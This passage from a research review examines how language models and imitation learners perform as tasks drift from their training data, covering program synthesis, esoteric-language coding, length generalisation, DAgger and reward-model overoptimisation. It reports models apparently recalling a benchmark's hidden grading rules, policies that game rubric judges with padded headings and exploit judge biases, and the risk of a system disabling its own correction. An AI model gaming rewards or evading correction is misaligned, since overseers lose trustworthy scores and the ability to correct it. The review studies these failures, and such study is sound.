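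A model may know a test's grading rules even when they are hidden from it during the test. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, was to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, yet *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. When solving tasks normally, it mentioned what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these could be good guesses, since choirs have fairly standard ranges and a more capable model may guess better.

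## Whether language models get worse as tasks move away from their training data

Researchers train their own language models on artificial tasks so that they can test them at a known distance from their training data. They can then choose a measure of distance before the test and check whether errors grow with it, as they should if step 3 of the extrapolation argument is correct.

### Seven million small programs

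In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed every arithmetic program that starts from a number x and applies at most six operations, such as addition, division, sine and square root. After discarding those without enough valid outputs, they had about 7 million. They gave a small transformer 1,000 input-output pairs from one program, and it had to write a program that produced the same outputs.

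They measured the distance between programs in two ways. One compares behaviour, meaning the shape of the graph each program draws. By this measure, x × x and x × x + x × x are at distance zero, because the second graph is a stretched copy of the first. The other compares syntax, meaning which operations a program applies to the results of other operations. By this measure, the distance between the same two programs is greater than zero.

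For each measure, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of the whole collection and drew a boundary around the nearest 80% of programs. They trained a model on programs inside the boundary and tested it on new programs from both sides. It solved these shares of them, in per cent:

| Measure of distance | Attempts allowed | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
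| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Syntax | 1 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Syntax | 10 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

For behaviour, the error rate stayed level outside the training data, which counts against step 3. But the results for syntax support step 3, because models did worse when a program needed an unfamiliar structure, though they could produce unfamiliar behaviour using familiar structures. Larger models did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but each equal gain required multiplying the computing power, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar syntax widened.

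Some of that gap may exist because programs with unusual structures are harder for any model to find. Voigt and colleagues did not train a reference model on programs from outside the boundary to test this.

In another experiment, they kept all kinds of program in the training data but changed how often each kind appeared. A model trained on programs with a wide spread of behaviours solved 30.5% of test programs chosen the same way as its training data, but only about 10% of those chosen for varied syntax. A model trained on programs that varied in both behaviour and syntax solved about 19% of the programs in every test set. Training on both kinds of variety therefore lowered the best score but made the model much less sensitive to how the test programs were chosen.

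When the test programs came from a different mixture than the training programs, the ones a model solved were on average closer to their nearest training program than the ones it failed. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly blend programs they have already seen. That conclusion may be too strong, because programs in sparsely covered regions may be harder, and blending does not easily explain why the results for behaviour were level. The models were also small, failed on most programs even inside the boundary, and had to write each program without intermediate reasoning.

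### New combinations of familiar operations

The models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments did write out their reasoning. The team's theorem assumed the decline, so the evidence for it has to come from these experiments.

The models applied two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem named two operations to perform in order, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

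A model trained on replace–replace, replace–move and move–replace got everything right on new strings with those pairs, but only 0.01% right on move–move. It always got the intermediate string right on move–move, then apparently replaced the letters, as it had after a move in training. With APPLE, this would mean correctly moving the first letter to the end to get PPLEA, then replacing the letters to get CCYRN instead of moving the first letter again to get PLEAP.

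Another model was trained only on replace–move and then tested on move–replace. Its final answers were all correct, but its intermediate strings were all wrong. The two operations produce the same final string in either order, so the model could reach the right answer by applying them in the order it had learned.

Some of the other tests are less informative. In one, the model had never seen the move operation, and it scored 0%. But these models started with no knowledge, and their training gave them no way to learn what the operation's name meant, so a person in their position would have failed too.

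Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

Adding examples of the missing pair as about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data was generally enough to fix the failures on new combinations. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models rely on patterns in their training data. It also fits step 2, on inductive bias. The original examples fit both a general rule (perform each named operation in turn) and a separate memorised recipe for each of the three pairs, and a few examples of the fourth pair are enough to rule out the three recipes.

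The blogger Sean Goedecke criticised the study for training a model of only about 600,000 parameters on data that was not language. Zhao and colleagues also found similar results with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and with two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, that they fine-tuned on the letter problems.

This answers the objection about size well, but the tasks were still very narrow. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, and training a model on three of them does little to make it learn the operations as reusable steps.

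### Rare programming languages

Existing programming languages offer a less artificial test. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) chose five that hardly anyone uses but that are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation. Brainfuck programs are written with only eight symbols, which control a row of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they counted 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace and 11 as Shakespeare.

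Five leading models attempted the same 80 problems in both common and rare programming languages, with documentation for each language. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any of the rare languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where execution moves around a two-dimensional grid. GPT-5.4 reached this score only when it could revise each program up to five times after seeing what went wrong. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, another rare language. Showing the models three solved examples raised their scores by less than one percentage point on average.

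Rarity does not fully explain these results, so they support step 3 less strongly than they appear to. The models did best in Befunge-98, which had only 86 projects, fewer than Brainfuck or Whitespace. These languages are also awkward by design. A model trained on as much Brainfuck as Python might still do worse in Brainfuck, but nobody has trained one to test this.

Much higher scores followed within three months. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six models as agents that could edit files, run their programs any number of times, and submit up to three solutions to each problem. On four of the five languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 scored 98.8%, compared with 13.8% for an earlier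 agent result on the EsoLang-Bench website.

GPT-5.4's score in Whitespace rose from 0% to 100% between the two studies. Both used the same problems and the same language, so the tasks were no closer to the model's training data in the second study. The studies differed in what the model could do while working on the problems.

The two strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, then ran the result to check it. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 characters, which passed every test. The generator can name memory cells and reuse pieces of code, whereas anyone writing Brainfuck by hand has to keep track of all this mentally.

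Sharma and colleagues then prohibited such generators, and the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the advantage came from working in a familiar language.

Weaker models needed more than advice to write generators. Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems after receiving that advice, but it solved 64 when given working helper code that contained no solutions. The same code raised Haiku 4.5's score only from 4 to 7.

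The strong agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. A defender of step 3 could reply that this shortened the distance from the training data, and that errors still depend on the remaining distance. But then the distance depends on the method a model finds as well as on the task, and is hard to know in advance. The agents also corrected themselves on an unfamiliar task, as step 4 requires of a general learner, with the help of a program that ran their code. However, nobody outside the companies knows how much Brainfuck these models had seen in training.

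### Longer problems

A task can also move away from the training data by getting longer, as with the 20-digit sums discussed earlier. Researchers call success on such tasks length generalisation. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), transformers still cannot reliably handle problems much longer than those in training, even after careful tuning.

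Accuracy sometimes drops suddenly as tasks move away from the training data. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. When the task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, the model was perfect on problems up to 1.6 times as long as those in training, and then its accuracy collapsed. An ordinary transformer's accuracy fell to chance beyond one link more than the training length. On logic problems, a version of the repeating design with a looser built-in structure was never perfect, but was still more than 90% accurate at 1.75 times the training length.

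In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied the theoretical limits of models that write out their reasoning and must still work when that reasoning is longer than in training. They found that with a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of encoding word positions, such models can solve only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers could solve. This probably excludes many problems that need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before.

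One difficulty for language models is finding the latest value of something in a long text that mentions it many times. This difficulty disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the size of the problem, because the model can then place distinct markers in its reasoning to help it find the value. In experiments, such markers also helped models generalise to problems longer than those they were trained on.

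Another solution is to keep each stretch of reasoning short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* describes Sudoku experiments in which the model reasoned in segments. The segments were about as long in the test as in training, but the total amount of reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. According to the paper, this setting is much easier than handling longer inputs.

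### Learning long chains from short ones

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on short problems can be enough for a model to solve long ones. In the paper's task, a model sees the links of two separate chains in jumbled order and a starting point on one chain, and has to name that chain's last point. It can write down any number of intermediate points, and is rewarded only for a correct final answer.

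The direct method is to follow the links one at a time, but the reward also allows a model to move back and forth along the chain, as long as it reaches the right end. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that training favours the direct method, provided enough training problems start near the end of a chain. After a training time that grows with the square of the chain's length, every step goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as we like. This holds for any starting point, including ones much further from the end than any in training.

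If all the training problems are long, the model learns almost nothing. At first its steps are partly random, and it sometimes jumps between the chains. If it starts near an end, it may reach that end before it jumps, so forward steps earn more reward than other steps. If it starts far away, it will almost certainly jump first and is then equally likely to finish on either chain. It therefore earns a reward about half the time whichever steps it took, so the rewards give almost no information about which steps are useful. The time needed to learn from such problems grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

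The proof covers a transformer with a single simplified layer, and assumes that it begins with a slight preference for going forward. Ran-Milo and colleagues got the same result in an experiment without most of the simplifying assumptions. They trained a one-layer model on chains of 12 points, with each problem starting at most four steps from the end. They then tested it from up to 11 steps away, and it solved every problem by following the links one by one. But the chains were the same length in training and testing, so the model never had to read a longer input.

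They found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model. The task was to work out the value of a variable from a set of linked equations, and the test used only problems of difficulty 15, which required the most reasoning. The model got 52.9% right after training on other problems of that difficulty, but 91.6% right after training on a mixture of easier problems, with difficulties from 1 to 10.

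This is difficult to reconcile with step 3, because training data that matched the test gave much worse results than data that stopped well short of the test's difficulty. But training only on very easy problems also failed, so the examples had to cover a good part of the difficulty range. This report returns later to training on easy cases in the hope of success on hard ones, for tasks where people cannot judge the hard cases.

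### Adding up the errors of familiar steps

Even a model that has learned the right procedure will fail more often on longer problems if its steps are slightly unreliable. If the model gets each step of the chain task right 99% of the time, it completes four steps without error 96% of the time and 11 steps 90% of the time. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) turns this idea into a general bound.

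Their model learns single steps and then has to combine them in a way it has never seen. For example, it might learn to translate English to French and French to German, and then have to translate English to German by way of French. If the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong, and everything before that step was correct. The chance of a wrong answer after T steps is therefore at most

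e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T,

where each e is the chance of a mistake at that step when all the earlier ones are right. With nine steps and a 0.5% chance of a mistake at each, the answer is wrong at most 4.5% of the time.

Liang and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the loss used in training:

loss on the whole task ≤ (B × k / ln 2) × (sum of the losses on the steps).

B is the largest possible loss and k is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes at each step. The factor k / ln 2 converts losses into mistakes. When a model picks a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that token is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss over the k tokens in the step is then at least (ln 2) / k.

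The bound has no term for the distance between the whole task and the training data. The earlier bound, based on total variation, guarantees nothing once the new tasks have no overlap with the old ones. A new combination of steps has no such overlap, but under the new bound its error stays small as long as the sum of the errors on the individual steps is small. Liang and colleagues construct a task where these errors do add up, so longer problems may still go wrong more often, at a rate that depends on how well the model performs the familiar steps.

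This assumes that the steps in the new task come from the same distribution as those in training. If they do not, the bound gains an extra term for each step, which measures how differently a model could perform on the old and new versions of that step. Distance from the training data then matters again, but for each step rather than the task as a whole.

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B on strings of six symbols. It had to carry out a list of operations, such as reversing the string or removing duplicates. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on lists of different lengths:

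| Lists in training | Model writes out its steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 operations | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 or 5 operations | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 operations | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

A model trained on lists of three operations got 79.3% right on lists of nine when it wrote out the steps, but only 5.1% when it had to give the answer directly. In a further test, one of the five operations appeared in training only on its own. Accuracy on lists of nine operations was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was restricted in this way.

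The errors nevertheless grew faster than they would by simple accumulation. A model with 99.3% accuracy on lists of three operations should get about 0.993³, or 98%, of lists of nine right if its steps are equally reliable throughout, because nine operations are three sets of three. The actual figure was 79.3%. A likely reason is that the model writes down the remaining operations at each step, and a model trained on lists of three had never seen a step with nine operations remaining. Including some lists of five in training reduced the shortfall.

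### Seeing the steps and learning the procedure

The model that Zhao and colleagues trained had also seen every step it needed. It had practised moving the first letter as the first operation and as the second, but it still failed when it had to do so twice. Besides practising each step, a model therefore has to learn it in a form it can use anywhere. The number of operations and combinations probably affects whether it does. Liang and colleagues used five operations instead of two, in many more combinations, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a recipe for each combination.

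Their model also wrote down the current string and the remaining operations after every step, so each step began from a complete description of the problem. When they removed this record, average accuracy on lists of seven operations fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

So error need not grow as tasks move away from the training data when a model has learned a reusable procedure and each step of the new problem is familiar. This also fits the results for small programs, where unfamiliar structures hurt performance but unfamiliar behaviour did not, and the results for agents that wrote Python to generate Brainfuck code. Step 3 is more plausible as a claim about individual steps than about whole tasks.

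Researchers need evidence that a model has learned the procedure besides its success on distant problems, or the condition would be circular. Ran-Milo and colleagues looked at the intermediate points their model wrote down and saw that it was following the links. Another check is to use a model's accuracy on short problems to calculate what it should score on slightly longer ones if the steps are equally reliable, then compare that with its actual score. This would have given a warning about the model trained on lists of three at five operations, where the model should have been about 98.9% accurate but scored 95.7%.

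## Systems that move themselves away from the human-labelled data

In most of the shifts described so far, something outside the model, such as a new hospital or a rarer programming language, changed the cases. A system that acts can also move itself outside its training distribution through what it learns or does. A self-driving car that steers slightly wrong then sees the road from a slightly wrong position, and a chatbot trained to score well starts to write answers unlike the ones people compared.

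### Imitation and compounding error

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, treats them as labelled data, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's own actions affect which situations it meets, which breaks the assumption behind a held-out score. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the demonstrations contain few examples of getting back from the edge. A learner that drifts towards the edge therefore has few labels to go by and is more likely to make another mistake.

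Suppose the learner chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the demonstrator meets, and each step of a run costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that over T steps

extra cost ≤ T² × ε.

If mistakes did not affect later steps, the extra cost would be at most T × ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that limit is 1, while the bound with the square, T² × ε, is 100. A bound of 100 guarantees nothing, because no run can cost more than that.

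*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square by imagining a learner that gets completely lost after its first mistake. At step t this learner is still on track only if it got all of the first t steps right, so the average number of steps lost is

the sum, for t from 1 to T, of 1 − (1 − ε)^t.

For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the average loss is about 37 steps. The quadratic growth is clearest in short runs, where doubling the length from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the average loss, from 0.53 steps to 1.97.

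This is a worst case, and the length of the run need not matter so much. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that minimises the negative-logarithm loss over N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. After n complete demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's runs differ from the demonstrator's by at most

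2 × ln(N/δ) / n,

where the difference is the square of the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, this is 0.034. It follows that the learner departs from the demonstrator's behaviour in at most 3.4% of runs, however long they are.

The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, so the same number of them can lower that rate. But the newer guarantee holds only if one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly, and a network that steers from camera images is unlikely to be able to match a human driver exactly.

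### Labels for the situations the learner reaches

The usual remedy is to collect labels in the situations the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) called their version DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The demonstrator drives first, and the learner trains on what the demonstrator did. Then the learner drives, while the demonstrator records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The learner trains again on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

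For a learner with an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, they proved that

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake costs at most three steps to put right, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3 to the cost, compared with 37 for the learner that gets lost. DAgger finds such a learner after enough rounds, provided that some single policy does well across all the situations collected.

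The guarantee therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise proves that, in the worst case, questioning the demonstrator during training gives no better guarantee than demonstrations alone.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a floating track that the kart can fall off. With ordinary imitation, extra laps of human driving did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 labelled images, the kart never fell off.

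In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get past one when pressed against it. An imitator in that position often stayed stuck. DAgger collected labels for those positions, and the imitator learned to free itself.

DAgger helped less when the learner had less influence on its inputs. In a handwriting test, the learner influenced only one input, its guess at the previous letter, and DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

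### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model's earlier output is also part of its later input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

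To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The models were less accurate on turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long, error-free histories better, but errors in the history still caused them to make new ones.

Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has produced itself, much as DAgger trains a driver on positions it has reached itself. Another is that these models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped the ordinary models, which supports the second explanation.

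If past errors do not cause new ones, small improvements in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer runs without a mistake. A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps.

### Optimising against a reward model

RLHF also moves a language model away from the human-labelled data, because training changes the answers that the reward model has to score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of the consequences.

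Measuring this with real people would have taken too many judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the gold reward, stood for what people actually want. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, which the system tries to raise.

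They raised it in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n selection can make the original model's rare answers more common, but it cannot produce an answer that model could not have written.

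Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward from best-of-n selection closely followed

R = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gains would be:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in gold reward |
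|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. The gain peaks at d = 2 and disappears by d = 4, although the proxy reward keeps rising.

For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d × (a − b × ln d), with different values of a and b. This curve also rises and then falls, and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

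This is some of the best evidence for step 3 of the extrapolation argument, because Gao and colleagues used a definite measure of distance and predicted results they had not yet seen. But KL divergence is not a universal measure of danger. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, and a higher one before the gold reward fell. Some changes to a policy, such as a harmless shift in style, increase the divergence without affecting either reward.

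Distance may be only part of the explanation. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise. Picking answers with a high proxy reward then partly means picking answers where the noise happens to be high. If the noise and the gold reward both follow bell curves with the same spread, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, only half a point of gold reward. Noise of this kind would slow the rise in gold reward but could not make it fall.

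Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because the answers had become too different from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn to favour length. That preference would stop working once the policy wrote answers longer than anyone wants.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty that RLHF normally uses had much the same effect as stopping training early, and at a given distance from the starting model the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

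The same rise and fall can happen without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. When they allowed the models to move far from the starting point, the summaries were often best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. One method, IPO, showed little or no decline in the largest model. Rafailov and colleagues think the decline happens because the training objective leaves too much of the model's behaviour undetermined, which is the problem described in step 2.

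### How much more comparisons can help

An obvious response is to collect more human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much this can achieve in a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The learner sees M comparisons, and its policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

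σ × √( 2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} ).

Here p is the probability that any given answer is a suitable candidate for a new prompt, so it represents how well the comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If p is 1, every past comparison is relevant to every new prompt. If p is 0.001, only about one in a thousand of the compared answers is a candidate.

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for the new prompt. The learner has no information about any other candidate, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. On average, the best of m independent draws from a bell curve is at most σ × √(2 ln m) above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with m.

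With p = 1 and K large enough not to limit the gain, 100,000 comparisons give a ceiling on the gain of about 4.9σ. A million comparisons raise it only to about 5.4σ. With p = 0.001, the ceilings are 3.3σ and 3.9σ. If K is 4 nats, the gain cannot exceed 2.8σ however many comparisons there are. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of pM. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

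The model treats all rewards as independent, which leaves out much of what makes reward models useful. In the model, a comparison gives no information about a similar answer that nobody compared. A real reward model might learn a rule, such as preferring factually correct answers, and apply it to answers it has never seen. The theorem therefore does not limit what a reward model with a good inductive bias could achieve.

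The experiments are a better guide because their reward models had to judge new answers to new prompts. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n selection to 128 other prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached.

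For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels contained realistic noise, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M) for this proxy, but √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies. The experiments therefore clearly show that the returns diminish sharply, but are less conclusive about the exact formula.

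Developers may also do worse than these peaks in practice, because finding the peaks required the gold reward, which a developer with only the proxy cannot see.

### Scores from a list of criteria

Developers increasingly replace the single score of a reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient when to seek urgent care. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it marks as met.

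Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B in this way on medical questions, using a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

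The weaker judge hardly ever rejected a criterion that the stronger one accepted, so nearly all their disagreement came from the weaker judge giving too much credit. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On science questions, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

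Both judges were language models, so the gold score measures quality only indirectly. A judge that was too strict or too generous by a constant amount could not have produced a falling curve, but one whose errors changed with the answers could have. The repetitive answers make a real loss of quality more likely.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that stronger judges greatly reduce judging mistakes but cannot make up for gaps in the rubric. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives figures for both. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65% during training. Under a strong judge this share showed no such trend, but judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

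Policies do not learn to exploit every flaw in a judge, however. In another experiment that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. The review also describes policies that were trained against judges that reason before scoring, and these policies ended up fooling the gold judge as well. A rising gold score therefore does not prove that the answers are getting better.

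### Relabelling as the policy moves

Another response is to apply DAgger's approach to reward models. People compare answers from the latest policy, developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues' Pong player was an early sign that fresh labels matter. When people made all their comparisons at the start of training, it learned only to prolong rallies.

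Paul Christiano has made a more general argument for this approach. A model may do badly when its cases change, but developers can retrain it on the new cases each time this happens. The total number of extra mistakes then stays limited even if the system runs for a long time. Suppose a system makes 100 million decisions in a year, its cases change 20 times, and it makes 500 extra mistakes after each change before retraining catches up. It would make 10,000 extra mistakes that year, or 0.01% of its decisions.

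DAgger's proof relies on the same idea, called a no-regret guarantee. Over many rounds, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. This guarantee is useful only if some available policy does well on all the cases.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for RLHF. If k rounds of relabelling divide a total distance d into equal parts, and each round starts afresh with the same a and b, the gold reward rises by

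b × d × ln k.

Four rounds therefore add twice as much as two. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it would imply unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested relabelling directly. They used small language models, with a larger reward model in place of human labellers. After one round, the larger model's score (the gold reward) collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at such distances. Training each round's reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

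The starting point of each round also mattered. It was safest to discard the latest policy and train again from the original model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from a policy that had already over-optimised an earlier reward model, better reward models often failed to repair it. New labels can therefore correct the reward model without undoing what the policy learned from the old one.

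These results make over-optimisation look manageable, but they do not refute step 3. Relabelling works by having people label the policy's new answers, so the policy never has to move far from its labelled data. It also depends on people being able to judge those answers, which they may not be when the problems are too hard.

The main objection to Christiano's argument is that a limit on the number of mistakes does not limit the harm they do. In the example above, if one extra mistake in 10,000 caused irreversible damage, we should expect such damage about once a year. Christiano agrees that this is the harder problem. The worst case is a system that mistakenly disables the process that would have corrected it, because it would not then be retrained.

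He hopes that developers can train systems to stay well away from irreversible actions, and can search for inputs that would cause such failures before the system meets them in use. A critic replied that avoiding catastrophe may not be separable from the rest of a large task. Many small decisions could go wrong in the same way at the same time, and taking a vote among them would not correct a shared error.

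## Training on labels from people who cannot judge the hardest cases

Relabelling keeps a reward model close to the policy's answers, but it works only if people can judge those answers, and sometimes they can't. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites research in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate answers and programs. In such cases, developers can train on the unreliable labels and hope that the errors do little harm, or train only on cases that people judge well and hope that what the system learns carries over to the rest.

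### Random and systematic errors

Some wrong labels do very little harm. Suppose there are K possible answers and each label is wrong with probability p, with the mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers. The right answer then gets a share 1 − p of the labels, and each wrong answer gets p / (K − 1). The right answer is still the most common label as long as

p < (K − 1) / K,

which is 90% for ten possible answers. When 80% of the labels are wrong, for example, the right answer still gets 20% of them and each wrong answer only about 9%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain neural networks, given enough data, become as accurate as any classifier can be whenever the error rate is below this threshold.

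Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, came close to the limit in practice. For every correctly labelled handwritten digit, they added 100 examples with random labels. On average, about 11 of every 101 labels for a digit were then right, and each wrong answer appeared about 10 times. The network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly, but it needed a larger training set to do so.

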